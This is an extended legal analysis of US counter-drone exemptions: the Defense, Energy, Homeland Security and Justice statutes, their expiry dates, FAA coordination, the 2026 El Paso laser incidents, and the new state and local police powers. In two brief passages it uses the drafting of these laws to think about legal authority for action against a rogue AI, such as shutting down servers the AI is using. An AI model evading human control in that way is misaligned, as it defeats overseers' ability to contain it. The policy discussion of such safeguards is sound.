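The list omits two laws that could still matter. The Stored Communications Act, which the ACLU's letter had named, protects messages and files held by a service provider. The exemption in section 124n therefore does not cover an agent who takes over a drone and then copies the pilot's old videos from a cloud server. The second law, 18 U.S.C. 1362, protects government and civil defence communications, and could still apply to an agent who knowingly cuts off an emergency network with a jammer.

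A 2022 proposal revived the blanket exemption from title 18. CDT (2022), a digital-rights group, replied that the stated need was to intercept wireless signals, and that an exemption from all of title 18 would give agencies "a blank check". In December 2025 Congress moved further toward CDT's position by replacing Defense's title 18 exemption with an exemption from only the six laws listed in section 124n. The simplest explanation is that the drafters wanted Defense's section, 130i, to match 124n. They may also have been striking a bargain, because section 130i now covers more sites and more people, and requires public reports on whether the drones that troops stopped were engaged in activity protected by the First Amendment. Neither explanation shows why the same act left Energy's blanket exemption unchanged.

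Defense probably lost little in day-to-day operations, since the six laws are the ones officials had worried about most, but it lost clear protection against charges under laws that are not on the list. An officer charged under one of those laws could argue that Congress had specifically permitted the action and that a specific permission prevails over a general prohibition. The prosecutor could answer that Congress named six laws and must have meant the rest to stay in force. Anyone who drafts an exemption for action against a rogue AI will face the same choice between a list and a blanket exemption. A list works only if its drafters foresee every law that a defender might break, while a blanket exemption also waives laws that nobody has considered.

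None of the three sections names the Communications Act, even though they all permit jamming. The 2017 proposal did not name it either, and left radio rules to a planned government-wide policy that had to ensure agencies complied with the law on radio frequencies. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 115–23*, offered that year by Representative Dunn of Florida, would have avoided the problem by letting the Defense Department act despite "any other provision of law", but Congress did not enact that wording.

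The gap is less serious for federal departments than for police, because the ban on jammers in section 302a applies mainly to non-federal bodies. Section 333, which bans interference with authorized radio stations, is a more plausible obstacle. But the exemptions expressly let officials interfere with radio communications that control a drone, and a court would probably not punish them for doing so. The departments would have a weaker defence if they knowingly blocked the phones of everyone nearby.

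### Which places qualify

The Department of Energy has the simplest definition of a covered facility or asset. The site must be in the United States, and the Secretary of Energy must identify it. It must also belong to or be under contract to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, or be a national security laboratory or a weapons production plant. Section 6227 does not require a risk assessment, and it names only the Secretary as the person who may act. Presumably the Secretary can delegate the work, since someone else has to operate the jammer, but the section does not specify to whom.

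Defense sites must serve a listed mission. Until December 2025 there were nine:

- nuclear deterrence
- missile defence
- national security space
- help in protecting the president and vice president
- air defence of the United States
- combat support agencies
- special operations
- making, storing, moving or scrapping high-yield explosive munitions
- major test ranges

Section 124n also lists the missions it covers, but they are mostly police work. Homeland Security may protect the operations of Customs and Border Protection, the people and places that the Secret Service guards, and federal buildings. Justice may protect its own buildings, federal courts and federal prisons, as well as people protected by the FBI or the Marshals Service, such as judges and witnesses. The Coast Guard may protect its authorized missions.

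Either department may also cover three kinds of temporary operation. The first is major events that the government has rated for security. Brunner told the 2018 hearing that the top category included political conventions and the State of the Union address, and that events with lower ratings ranged from the Kentucky Derby to the annual football game between Oklahoma's two largest universities.

Federal teams may also protect a mass gathering if the state's governor asks. The protection must be for a stated time and place and within available resources, and the federal team cannot delegate its powers to local police. Had the law been in force, the governor could have requested protection for the Davenport road race that Glawe described. But the country has so many races, fairs and parades that federal teams could not have granted most such requests.

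Lastly, the departments may protect an active federal investigation, emergency response or security operation. The ACLU's letter had warned that this category could fit almost any situation involving federal officers, including disasters where news organizations fly drones. Congress kept the category but limited it to a specified time and place. It also removed two provisions from the bill introduced in May 2018. One would have let a state attorney general request help for a mass gathering, and the other would have covered the response to any national security threat that could involve a drone.

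Even for a mission on the list, Homeland Security or Justice must also identify the particular site as high-risk and as a potential target. It does this through a risk-based assessment, which it coordinates with the Secretary of Transportation where airspace is affected. Officials weigh what might happen if they failed to stop a drone against the harm that stopping it could cause. They must consider, for example, whether the site is in a populated area or open to the public, whether their equipment could disrupt wireless communications, and whether they can give aircraft operators reasonable notice.

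Congress made an exception for Secret Service protection and rated events, which the departments may presume to be high-risk targets. This makes sense for a president whose schedule changes during the day. Section 130i also requires a risk-based assessment but does not list what it must include, so Defense has more freedom to design its own.

### From protecting sites to enforcing the law

Section 124n of the U.S. Code originally allowed action only against a "credible threat" to a covered facility or asset. It let each department define that term in consultation with the Secretary of Transportation. The Senate committee's version of September 2018 would have required the departments to consider the danger of injury or death, the loss of sensitive national security information and severe economic damage, but Congress dropped those factors from the final law. The digital-rights group EFF (2018)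 objected that the departments could act without an immediate threat or any danger to human life.

EFF was right that a definition written by the agencies it binds is a weak restraint. But requiring an immediate threat might have made the power useless. A drone flying at 40 miles an hour crosses the 1,000-foot range of many counter-drone systems in about 17 seconds, leaving very little time to establish what its pilot intends. A requirement of danger to life or safety would have been easier to work with, but it would have excluded a drone photographing a protected witness's house.

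The SAFER SKIES Act relaxed the test in December 2025. Homeland Security and Justice may now take any of the six actions where necessary "to enforce the law, protect the public, or to mitigate a credible threat" to a covered facility or asset. The U.S. Code also no longer requires the departments to define a credible threat, and it contains no definition of its own.

On the most natural reading, an agent relying on either of the first two purposes would not need a credible threat, a covered facility or a risk-based assessment. Suppose a dealer uses a drone to deliver drugs to a city park. Before the change, an agent could normally take control of the drone only if the delivery threatened a site or an operation on the list. Now the agent could do so just to enforce the drug laws. Taken literally, the words would also cover a hobbyist who had broken a minor flying rule, although the action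 would still have to be necessary and any seizure would have to be reasonable under the Fourth Amendment.

A narrower reading has some support. Congress added nearly the same words to the definition of a covered facility or asset, which now includes sites that relate to a federal mission "necessary to enforce the law, protect the public". That addition would be almost pointless if officials could already enforce the law anywhere. But the expiry clause lists covered facilities, protecting the public and enforcing the law separately, which suggests they are three separate powers. The broader reading seems more likely to prevail. Even under the narrower one, officials could identify far more sites than before.

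The change also undercuts an assurance Congress received in 2018. When Senator James Lankford asked who would decide when to use the new powers, Chang replied that only personnel with safety, security or protection duties could use them, so the bill would not create "a broad sweeping investigative tool". Congress removed that condition in 2025. Personnel now need only have federal law enforcement, correctional, or homeland or national security duties, as a large share of both departments' staff do.

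It also widened the definition of personnel from officers and employees of the two departments to include contractors, people on loan from elsewhere and people the government has deputized. The bill introduced in 2018 would have covered Homeland Security's contractors, but the law Congress passed that October did not cover them. Defense's contractors must complete certified training on the equipment they will use. Section 124n sets no equivalent condition for contractors, though it requires the departments to conduct training before they use new technology.

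Committee reports are unlikely to settle what the new words mean. Neither chamber's original defence bill contained the new powers for state and local police at the centre of the SAFER SKIES Act, and the White House pushed for them in the final text, according to *Drone Mitigation Authorities Included for State and Local Law Enforcement*, an alert from AAAE, an association of airport executives. Representative Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the House transportation committee, complained that the administration had "air-dropped" its proposal in place of a bill that three committees had worked on, the trade news site Unmanned Airspace reported. The final text shows some signs of haste. For example, the clause limiting the departments' authority still cites a subsection that no longer contains the list of missions.

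### The Coast Guard abroad

A covered facility or asset must be in the United States or its waters. The original section 124n therefore gave no exemption to a Coast Guard crew that encountered a smuggler's drone on the high seas. Criminal law could still apply to the crew there, as the Office of Legal Counsel's 1994 opinion on drug flights had shown.

Congress solved this in 2025 with a clause providing that the six laws "may not be construed to apply" to Coast Guard activities outside the United States that relate to mitigating drone threats. Under this clause, a crew does not need a credible threat, a covered facility or a risk-based assessment, and is not limited to the six permitted actions. The clause applies whether the Coast Guard is acting under section 124n or any other law.

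The clause removes prohibitions without granting new power, so the Coast Guard needs authority from other laws to act. That is easier for the Coast Guard than for most agencies because it already had broad authority to stop and search vessels at sea. Congress may also have been more willing to drop the site-by-site limits abroad because a jammer on the open ocean is much less likely to disrupt an airport or a city's phones.

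### Drones over Langley and other bases

In December 2023, unidentified drones flew on several nights over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, the home of a wing of F-22 fighters. The military did not shoot any of them down. An air force base's authority to shoot down a drone depends largely on what the drone is doing and what the base is for.

Every base in the United States, whether or not it is a covered facility, may defend itself against a hostile act or clear hostile intent, according to a footnote in the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026). A drone that dives at a parked fighter would meet that standard, but one that circles overhead, perhaps filming, may not. To jam or seize the circling drone, a base generally needs authority under section 130i.

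Under the law as it stood in 2023, the exemption covered Langley, a fighter base, only if it served one of the nine missions, most plausibly air defence of the United States, and the Department of Defense had identified it through a risk-based assessment. Even then, its commanders needed suitable equipment and permission to use it.

The inspector general's staff found problems at each of these steps. They visited ten sites where drones had intruded and interviewed officials from 31 defence organizations. The department had listed its covered sites in 2018, but by May 2025 its policy office and the military services were keeping separate, conflicting lists. A covered base then had to submit test results, safety and legal assessments, and proof that it had consulted other agencies. Since May 2020, it also had to buy the equipment and test it in an operational setting before applying for permission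 to use it, so a commander could spend heavily on a jammer and still not be allowed to switch it on. The inspector general found that a large percentage of installations had no operational approval.

Luke Air Force Base in Arizona trains 75 percent of the world's F-35 pilots, but it was not a covered facility because officials believed that training was not one of the listed missions, according to Military Times' *Bureaucratic confusion leaves DOD sites exposed to drones, DOD IG says* (2026). Unmanned Airspace reported that Air Force Plant 42 and a Newport News facility were not covered either. Navy officials told the inspector general that covered status would not have been enough for their Newport News shipbuilding office, because its guards were contractors and section 130i did not then let contractors operate counter-drone equipment.

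Congress did not include training among the nine missions, but the inspector general blamed the problem on department policy, which did not explain how missions such as training could fit within them. A lawyer could reasonably have argued that a base that trains fighter pilots directly relates to air defence. But officials had little reason to make that argument when they had to follow more than 20 overlapping policies, some of which contradicted each other.

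The December 2025 amendments removed some of these limits. Defense may now protect any other installation closed to the public if the Secretary decides that the particular site is critical to national defence. The Secretary must certify this to the Secretary of Transportation, the attorney general and the relevant committees of Congress. Langley and Luke could qualify this way even if no other mission fits. Congress also added help for officials responding to incidents involving nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological weapons or high-yield explosives. It also allowed the use of trained contractors, which deals with the Navy's problem at Newport News.

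But coverage is still not automatic. Section 130i does not cover a base that serves none of the other missions until the Secretary certifies it, and every site needs a risk-based assessment. A surprise series of drone flights over an uncertified base could end before certification was complete. The amendments also do not require Defense to simplify its approval packages. According to WFMD, a radio station in Maryland, the department issued new counter-drone guidance that same month, which the inspector general did not assess. The inspector general had recommended that a new joint task force write a single policy for the whole department. The Secretary of the Army accepted that recommendation, but it was still open in January 2026.

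Congress seems to expect further gaps in the exemption's coverage. The Defense Department must now tell the armed services committees by 1 April each year which additional missions should qualify and which sites those missions would add.

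## Expiry dates, aviation safety checks and privacy limits

Congress first gave the Homeland Security and Justice Departments their exemption, section 124n, for only four years, until 5 October 2022. An end date should make Congress reconsider a power before renewing it. Congress renewed this one nine times between December 2022 and March 2025, and changed only the date each time.

The dates below come from the notes to section 124n in the U.S. Code, except the November 2025 extension, which appears in the Congressional Record's *Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2026* (2025).

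| Extension became law | New end date | Gap since the previous end date |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2022 | 30 September 2023 | 12 weeks on paper |
| 30 September 2023 | 18 November 2023 | None |
| 17 November 2023 | 3 February 2024 | None |
| 19 January 2024 | 9 March 2024 | None |
| 8 March 2024 | 11 May 2024 | None |
| 16 May 2024 | 1 October 2024 | 5 days on paper |
| 26 September 2024 | 20 December 2024 | None |
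| 21 December 2024 | 14 March 2025 | Overnight |
| 15 March 2025 | 30 September 2025 | Overnight |
| 12 November 2025 | 30 January 2026 | 6 weeks |
| 18 December 2025 | 30 September 2031 | None |

The gaps in 2022 and May 2024 may not be real. A temporary funding law can extend a power without amending its text, and the Code's notes omit at least one such extension, from November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025) describes the power as "serially extended" through funding laws after its original end date, so one of those laws probably covered the autumn of 2022.

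Some extensions were very short. The January 2024 extension added five weeks, which is little use to a department deciding whether to buy equipment or train staff. On 20 December 2024, Senator Gary Peters warned colleagues that the power would expire at midnight (Congressional Record, 2024). The bill before the Senate would have extended it to September 2025, but the law enacted the next day extended it only to March 2025.

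Officials from two administrations complained about the short extensions. In November 2023 Alejandro Mayorkas, then Secretary of Homeland Security, told a House committee that any lapse would entail "serious risks", including to the protection of the president (WHYY, *Federal officials’ authority to track and disable drones set to expire*). Steven Willoughby, who helped run the department's counter-drone programme, raised the issue again in July 2025 testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

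### The lapse of October 2025

The power lapsed for six weeks. House Republicans had put another extension into a temporary funding bill, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Drone Take-Down Powers Extended in Stopgap Spending Proposal* (2025). The House passed the bill on 19 September, but it failed twice in the Senate, and the drone power expired when much of the government shut down on 1 October. The extension failed because of the bill it was in. Magill (2025), in *Counter-UAS Authority Expires Amid Government Shutdown*, noted that the lapse came during unusual bipartisan agreement that the country needed stronger measures against drones.

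A drone industry association said that the two departments no longer had legal authority to stop drones near airports, federal facilities and major events. The Justice Department replied that the FBI, the Marshals Service and the Bureau of Prisons "retain detection capabilities" and would help state and local partners investigate drone crimes. In the statement Magill quoted, the department did not claim any power to jam a drone or take it over.

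The lapse of section 124n also affected detection, because the section had protected officials who read a drone's signals. Agents could still use radar and cameras, but decoding a drone's signals again exposed them to the same legal risks as police without an exemption. The Defense and Energy Departments could still protect their own sites, because their exemptions are in separate laws.

On 27 October Peters and others introduced a bill to restore the power for three years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Shutdown Blocks Extension of Drone Fighting Authority* (2025). The funding law of 12 November restored the power before the bill could, extending it until 30 January 2026.

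That law may also have filled the gap retroactively, because its section 119 treats the period it covers as having begun on 1 October. Congress expressly stopped another extension in the law, of a $5,000 charge on people convicted of certain crimes, from applying retroactively, but put no such limit on the drone clause. An officer who had jammed a drone in mid-October could therefore argue that the exemption covered the act. But nobody could have known in mid-October that Congress would do this, so a cautious agency would still have kept its jammers off.

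The SAFER SKIES Act replaced the temporary date in December. The Homeland Security and Justice powers now end on 30 September 2031, and those of state and local agencies end three months later. Defense's exemption ends on 31 December 2030 according to section 130i of the U.S. Code, which is a better authority than the press reports that give other dates. Energy's exemption, section 6227, covers the whole of title 18 and has no end date, while the departments with narrower exemptions must return to Congress to renew them. This may be because Energy's power applies at fewer sites, since it covers only nuclear weapons facilities.

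### The duty to coordinate with the FAA

Jammers can disturb the navigation equipment of passing airliners. A laser beam that misses its target keeps travelling and could blind a pilot, according to a drone expert in ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser* (2026).

Section 124n requires Homeland Security and Justice to coordinate with the FAA whenever an action might affect aviation safety or the use of airspace. Defense must coordinate with the FAA and the Secretary of Transportation before it issues guidance or otherwise uses section 130i in a way that might affect aviation. If the Secretary of Transportation warns that Defense's methods would harm civil aviation safety, Defense must consult on how to reduce the harm. Defense, Justice and the FAA must also run a joint committee that meets at least three times a year.

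Neither section defines "coordinate". A department could read the word as a duty to tell the FAA what it plans to do, while the FAA could read it as a duty to wait for an answer. Both sections also state that they do not give any department another's authority, so the FAA gains no power to forbid a laser shot and the other departments gain none to manage air traffic. If the FAA and a department cannot agree, the FAA can still use its existing power to close the airspace.

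A law on action against rogue AI would raise the same question, because shutting down a server that an AI is using could also cut off a hospital or bank that shares it. Someone would have to decide whether to warn the organisations at risk, consult them or let them veto the shutdown.

### The El Paso closure

Fort Bliss, an Army base in Texas, borders El Paso International Airport. In early February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth agreed to let Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of Homeland Security, use a military laser there, an official told ABC News. The FAA was worried about the laser's effect on civilian aircraft. It planned to discuss this with the Pentagon on 20 February, according to The Week's *El Paso airspace closure tied to FAA-Pentagon standoff*.

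Border officers used the laser before that meeting. A US official told NPR that the officers believed they were firing at a drug cartel's drone, but that the target now appears to have been a mylar party balloon (Michigan Public, *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology*, 2026).

Late on Tuesday 10 February the FAA ordered the airspace within ten miles of El Paso closed for ten days, citing only "special security reasons". The FAA's administrator reportedly did this without notifying anyone higher up, according to AVweb's *Conflicting Accounts Emerge Following El Paso Airspace Shutdown*. The FAA lifted the order the next morning, after nearly eight hours by ABC News' count. By then airlines had cancelled seven arrivals and seven departures, and medical evacuation flights had diverted to Las Cruces, New Mexico, about 45 miles away. El Paso's mayor, Renard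 Johnson, learned of the closure only after the FAA had announced it, and said the city had seen no such disruption since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The government said publicly that cartel drones had crossed the border. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy wrote that the FAA and the military had acted swiftly and that "the threat has been neutralized". Representative Veronica Escobar, whose district includes El Paso, replied that this was not what Congress had heard. Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, said she had no information about drones on the border.

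Anonymous officials gave a different explanation to several news organisations. Three people familiar with the matter told the Associated Press that the closure stemmed from the Pentagon's plan to test the laser without waiting for the February meeting (Kim, Finley and colleagues, 2026, *Pentagon-FAA dispute over lasers to thwart cartel drones led to airspace closure*). ABC News' sources pointed to the earlier shot, which they said CBP had fired without telling the FAA. Another source, cited by The Texas Tribune (2026), said the military had told the FAA its plans and had already been operating for several days.

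The dispute over the laser is the more convincing explanation. Officials detected more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the southern border in the last six months of 2024, or about 148 a day, and the FAA did not routinely close a city's airspace in response. Tony Gonzales, a Republican congressman from the border region, said of such incursions, "It's a Wednesday for us." The administration offered reporters no evidence for its account.

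The accounts of what the FAA knew are harder to reconcile, but may conflict less than they seem to. The military could have told FAA officials about its plans without getting their agreement, and each side could then believe it had followed the law. CBP presumably relied on section 124n, which covers its security operations, and it would still have had to coordinate with the FAA when using a borrowed military laser.

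Even the result of the shot is uncertain. *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by OPB, said that the earlier firing had not hit a target. In June, Representative Gabe Vasquez of New Mexico was still seeking an official report on the closure (Lopez, 2026, *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport*).

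### A second laser shot and the agreements that followed

On 26 February the military used a laser to shoot down a drone near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles from El Paso. The drone belonged to CBP, lawmakers told Funk and Toropin (2026). CBP had not told the Pentagon it was flying there, according to New York Times reporting relayed by DroneXL (2026).

In a joint statement carried by The Jerusalem Post, the Pentagon, the FAA and CBP said that the drone had seemed threatening and was in military airspace, with no commercial aircraft nearby. The FAA closed more airspace in response, and The War Zone's *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small* (2026) reported that the restrictions would last four months.

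If the balloon story is right, neither of the two known targets was hostile. Better coordination with the FAA would have protected airliners in both cases, but the border officers still would not have known they were aiming at a balloon. At Fort Hancock, the military lacked CBP's flight plan. The duty to coordinate in section 130i mainly concerns aviation officials and does not require the military to check with other agencies that fly drones nearby.

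The Pentagon and the FAA agreed in March to test the laser together in New Mexico (Ding, 2026, *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico*). On 10 April the FAA (2026) announced that it had watched the demonstrations and completed a safety assessment, which concluded that proper safety controls were in place and the system did not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft. According to Small Wars Journal's *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (2026), the accompanying agreement allows pre-approved use under set conditions, so the FAA should need fewer emergency airspace closures.

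This assessment came two months after the February shot near Fort Bliss. It does not establish that the shot was safe, because its conclusion depends on safety controls that may not have been in place then. The FAA's announcement also did not list the controls or include any measurements, so outsiders cannot judge how much safety margin the controls leave.

On 9 November 2026 the Defense, Transportation, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice Departments announced a broader agreement to work with the FAA and the FCC when developing systems to detect, track, stop or take over drones. The FAA will review each proposed system quickly, assess its risks, share any data that shows a danger and recommend ways to reduce it. The departments did not publish the agreement's text. When Vincent (2026) asked for it for *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*,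 the Pentagon declined to add to the press release.

The most useful change is the review during development, which gives the FAA a chance to object before anyone fires. The agreement covers all the departments that have exemptions. According to the press release, which does not mention a veto, the FAA can take "its own protective measures, including restricting airspace" if it thinks a system needs more safeguards. The FAA restricted airspace at El Paso, and if the agencies disagree again, passengers could again face much of the disruption.

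### Limits on intercepted signals

Sections 124n and 130i contain similar privacy rules. Officials may intercept a drone's communications only as far as needed to support one of the six permitted actions. They must respect the First and Fourth Amendments. They may keep records only as long as necessary, and normally for no more than 180 days.

The 180-day limit has wide exceptions. A department may keep a record longer if another law requires it, or if the department needs the record to investigate or prosecute a violation of law, to support a continuing security operation, or for a lawsuit. The violation does not have to involve drones. If a signal leads FBI agents to a pilot they are already investigating for tax fraud, they can keep the record for as long as they need it for that case.

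Homeland Security and Justice may also disclose intercepted communications outside the two departments when necessary to investigate or prosecute any violation of law. Defense may share them with civilian police for an investigation connected with a counter-drone action, but its section gives no general permission to share them for other crimes. The ACLU objected in 2018 that officials could use what they learned for unrelated purposes. That objection still applies to section 124n, but less so to section 130i.

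In December 2025, Congress also loosened a rule on sharing intercepted communications. The two departments could already share threat information with local police during a security operation, but not the communications they intercepted. They can now share those that belong to an "aeronautical communications system". If a drone's control link counts as one, the new exception could cover most of what a detection system collects.

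Enforcement of the privacy limits is also weak. Each section requires the department's regulations or guidance to ensure that records are not kept too long, but does not directly forbid an officer to keep a signal for a year. Neither section gives the pilot an express right to sue if the department breaks its own rules. The main outside check is Congress, which depends on the departments to report their own conduct.

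### Reports to Congress and figures on use

Homeland Security and Justice must brief several congressional committees every six months, jointly with the Secretary of Transportation. They must describe their actions against drones, including actions that may have injured someone or damaged private property. They must also describe cases in which they kept communications for more than 180 days or shared them outside the two departments. Within 30 days of deploying a new technology, they must notify the committees and explain how they considered limiting its effects on air traffic. The briefings must be unclassified, but section 124n does not require the departments to publish them.

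Defense must tell the public more. Since March 2026 it has had to publish a report every six months on its detection and mitigation activities. In a separate annual report, first due in June 2026, it must count the detections, mitigations and interceptions, identify any violations of the privacy rules, and state whether troops acted properly each time they seized or destroyed a drone. Someone would need these figures to judge whether a department uses its exemption sparingly, but Congress has not required Homeland Security or Justice to publish them.

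Public figures for those two departments therefore come largely from testimony and press releases:

- Homeland Security had deployed counter-drone equipment nearly 1,500 times by July 2025, according to its testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee. If the count starts with the law of October 2018, that is about four deployments a week.
- The FBI and Homeland Security seized more than 700 drones in restricted airspace across the 11 US host cities of the 2026 World Cup, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. FBI Director Kash Patel repeated the figure in the November announcement, as Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026) reported.

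Neither number measures how often officials did something that would otherwise be a crime. A deployment means that a team took equipment to a site, where it may have seen no drones. A seizure can mean that officers took over a drone in flight, or that they found the pilot in a car park and confiscated the drone. The World Cup operation used ground teams of federal and local personnel to intercept unauthorized drones, so many of the 700 seizures may not have needed jamming or hacking.

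In testimony that predates the El Paso incident, Homeland Security also said it had carried out all its deployments without infringing anyone's First or Fourth Amendment rights or significantly affecting air traffic. This is a strong claim, and outsiders cannot test it without published case records.

### Claims for damage and fines

If troops disable a drone and it falls on someone's car, the car's owner can seek compensation. Section 130i allows claims for lost property, injury and death under the military's own claims procedures and the Federal Tort Claims Act, the general law on suing the United States for its employees' negligence. Section 124n, which covers the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice, has no such clause, but the act probably applies to them anyway because it covers federal agencies generally. However, the act excludes claims based on an official's policy judgement,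 and the government could argue that the decision to shoot down a drone was such a judgement.

The claims clause in section 130i would not help travellers stranded at El Paso, because it covers harm from the six permitted actions, and closing the airspace is not one of them.

The SAFER SKIES Act added penalties for acting against a drone without the required federal coordination. Anyone with authority under section 124n who does so knowingly risks a civil fine of up to $100,000 per violation, or suspension of that authority until the attorney general or the Secretary of Homeland Security has reviewed the case. The attorney general can sue to collect the fines.

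This clause took effect on 17 January 2026, a few weeks before border officers fired the laser near Fort Bliss. Its wording could have covered them if they knowingly failed to coordinate with the FAA. But the attorney general would have had to sue officers of another federal department, or the department itself. The other official who could have suspended CBP's authority was the Secretary of Homeland Security, who is in charge of CBP. A local police department has more reason to fear the penalty, because it is not part of the federal government, whose officials enforce it. The clause does not apply to troops acting under section 130i, which has no fine of its own.

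## The extension to state and local police

The SAFER SKIES Act gives police their own clause, section 124n(a)(2) of the U.S. Code. It exempts them from the same six federal laws as Homeland Security and Justice, and permits the same six actions, from tracking a drone to destroying it. It also applies "notwithstanding the laws of any particular State, local, Tribal, or territorial jurisdiction", a phrase absent from the federal half of the section.

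Federal officers seldom need an exemption from state law, because the Constitution already gives them some protection from state prosecution for acts that federal law authorizes. City police officers have less protection. Without the phrase, an officer who decoded a drone's signal might have been safe from the federal Wiretap Act but still have broken a state wiretap law. Taken literally, the phrase would also let a sheriff jam a drone after the state legislature had forbidden it. The wording contains no limit, though Congress may not have meant to go that far.

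### What police may protect, and from what

Police may protect people, facilities and assets, venues for large gatherings, critical infrastructure, and prisons and jails. "People, facilities and assets" covers almost anything, since no list of missions restricts it. Police also do not need the "covered facility" designation that federal departments use. A senior official in the police agency decides whether a place qualifies, under the interim rule of July 2026, which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as part of *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System Authority for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement*. The police in Davenport could now guard the road race where Glawe saw six drones, without asking the governor to request federal help.

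State and local police may act only against a credible threat, while federal agents may also act to enforce the law or protect the public. The rule adds that police may not use the power solely to collect evidence for a prosecution, although they may use evidence they come across while protecting something. Before taking over a drug dealer's drone in a city park, an officer would have to identify a risk to people or to the park. An officer could more easily justify stopping a delivery to a prison, because the rule treats a payload that suggests contraband as a sign of a threat.

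The interim rule defines a credible threat at length, while the federal half of section 124n now has no definition. A reasonable person with the officer's training and experience must be able to conclude, from everything known at the time, that the drone poses an "articulable risk". The evidence might be intelligence, an unusual attachment, a flight through restricted airspace or a pilot who ignores warnings. Before jamming, seizing control of or destroying a drone, the officer also needs a current sign that this drone is dangerous. A history of drone drops at a prison is not enough on its own, but detecting another drone there at the usual hour may be.

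The definition is loose in one respect, because breaking the FAA's flight rules counts as an indicator of a threat, and a single indicator can be enough if it is strong enough. An officer could argue that a hobbyist who flew over a festival without permission met the test. The main safeguard is a separate proportionality requirement. Police must use the least disruptive method that will work, warn first if they have the time and equipment, and hold back if acting would endanger the public more than the drone does. They also may not count activity protected by the First Amendment as evidence of a threat, which should help a journalist filming a protest.

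The rule also sets how much of a drone's signal police may intercept. They may intercept control communications, which include the pilot's commands, the drone's position reports and its serial number. Video counts as a control communication only when the pilot is steering by it because other navigation data is missing or inadequate. Officers do not have to make that judgement during the flight, because the agency sorts the recordings afterwards.

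### What an agency must do before and after acting

The Act gave the two departments 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to publish regulations. They released an interim rule on 1 July that took effect the same day. The departments skipped the usual comment period, citing the deadline and the urgency of the threat, and instead took comments until 4 September, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026).

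The table lists the main steps, as described by Crowell & Moring and in the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026).

| When | Detection and warning only | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Before any operation | Online course and test; agency policy | The same, plus a two-week residential course and tactical procedures in the policy |
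| At least 30 days before | – | Advance notice through an FBI portal |
| At least 7 days before | – | Submission of the signed operations plan |
| At the start | Signed operations plan in place | Signed plan and advance coordination both complete |
| Within 5 minutes of switching on | – | Notice to air traffic control |
| Within 48 hours afterwards | Report, if officers confiscated a drone | Report |
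| Every six months | Report on all operations | Report on all operations |

Suppose a county sheriff wants to guard a fair that opens on 1 September. The sheriff's deputies must first take a free online training course, and each automatically receives a certificate after passing the test. The certificate lets a deputy decode a drone's signals, warn the pilot and confiscate the drone, for example after it has landed.

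To jam a drone or take it over, a deputy must also complete the course at the FBI's National Counter-UAS Training Center at Redstone Arsenal, Alabama, and hold the FAA's certificate for drone pilots. A shorter course is available for people who will work only at prisons and jails. The certified deputy must personally give the command that stops the drone.

Crowell & Moring noted that a deputy with only the online certificate may not jam a drone, even in an emergency. Brunner predicted that officers would act anyway. A deputy who did so would have to rely on the general law about defending other people.

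Police need no certificate to detect drones with cameras, microphones or radar, because they can use these without an exemption. The requirement covers only equipment that they could not lawfully use without relief from the surveillance laws. This distinction has mattered more since 1 December 2026, when the Justice Department's assurance to untrained police who had tracked drones stopped covering new operations. Two days later, *DOJ greenlights drone-detection tactics for law enforcement* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that the department had clarified which detection technologies police could use without violating those laws. The approved ways to stop a drone remained limited.

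Next, the sheriff needs approved equipment. Six federal agencies jointly maintain a list of permitted technology categories and a second list of specific products. Once the agencies list products in a category, police may use only those. Until then, they may use any product in the category if the operator holds the mitigation certificate and has completed the manufacturer's training.

The sheriff's office must then send its advance notice by 2 August. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the notice to give the dates, location, equipment and radio settings, and to describe the surrounding airspace. The operations plan, which assesses the risks, is due by 25 August. A senior official other than the jammer's operator must sign the plan, and the agency's lawyer must certify it, or the local prosecutor if the agency has no lawyer.

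A deputy who switches on the jammer during the fair must make sure air traffic control is told within five minutes, or as soon as practicable, and again when the action ends. An airliner on approach can travel more than ten miles in five minutes, so aircraft have to be protected mainly by the earlier coordination with the FAA.

If a deputy stops a drone, the deputy's agency has 48 hours to report the date, time and place, the threat, the method and any known effects to the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. Like federal agencies, it must normally delete intercepted communications within 180 days, but it must also keep a searchable record of how it handled the data for at least six years. Federal officials can audit the agency. An agency that knowingly skips the coordination steps risks the fine or suspension that Congress created in 2025, though a first procedural violation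 is not penalized if the agency acted in good faith and reported the violation itself.

This timetable works for a fair or a football match but is poorly suited to drones that appear without warning, as they did over Langley. A prison or power station can prepare by having a standing plan approved for up to 365 days, but a hospital that has never had a drone problem is unlikely to have such a plan.

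### The gap in radio law

Like the federal exemptions, the police clause leaves the Communications Act in force. Police therefore still needed permission to transmit and relief from the rules on jamming equipment. The FCC could grant both, but it could not waive section 333, the statutory ban on wilful interference, so it had to decide whether the ban applied.

The FCC dealt with all three problems on 2 July 2026, the day after the interim rule came out. Its *Counter-UAS Spectrum Authority for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement* (2026) gave police throughout the country authority to transmit for 180 days and waived 18 parts of the agency's rules as far as necessary. A separate order let manufacturers import the equipment and sell it to police.

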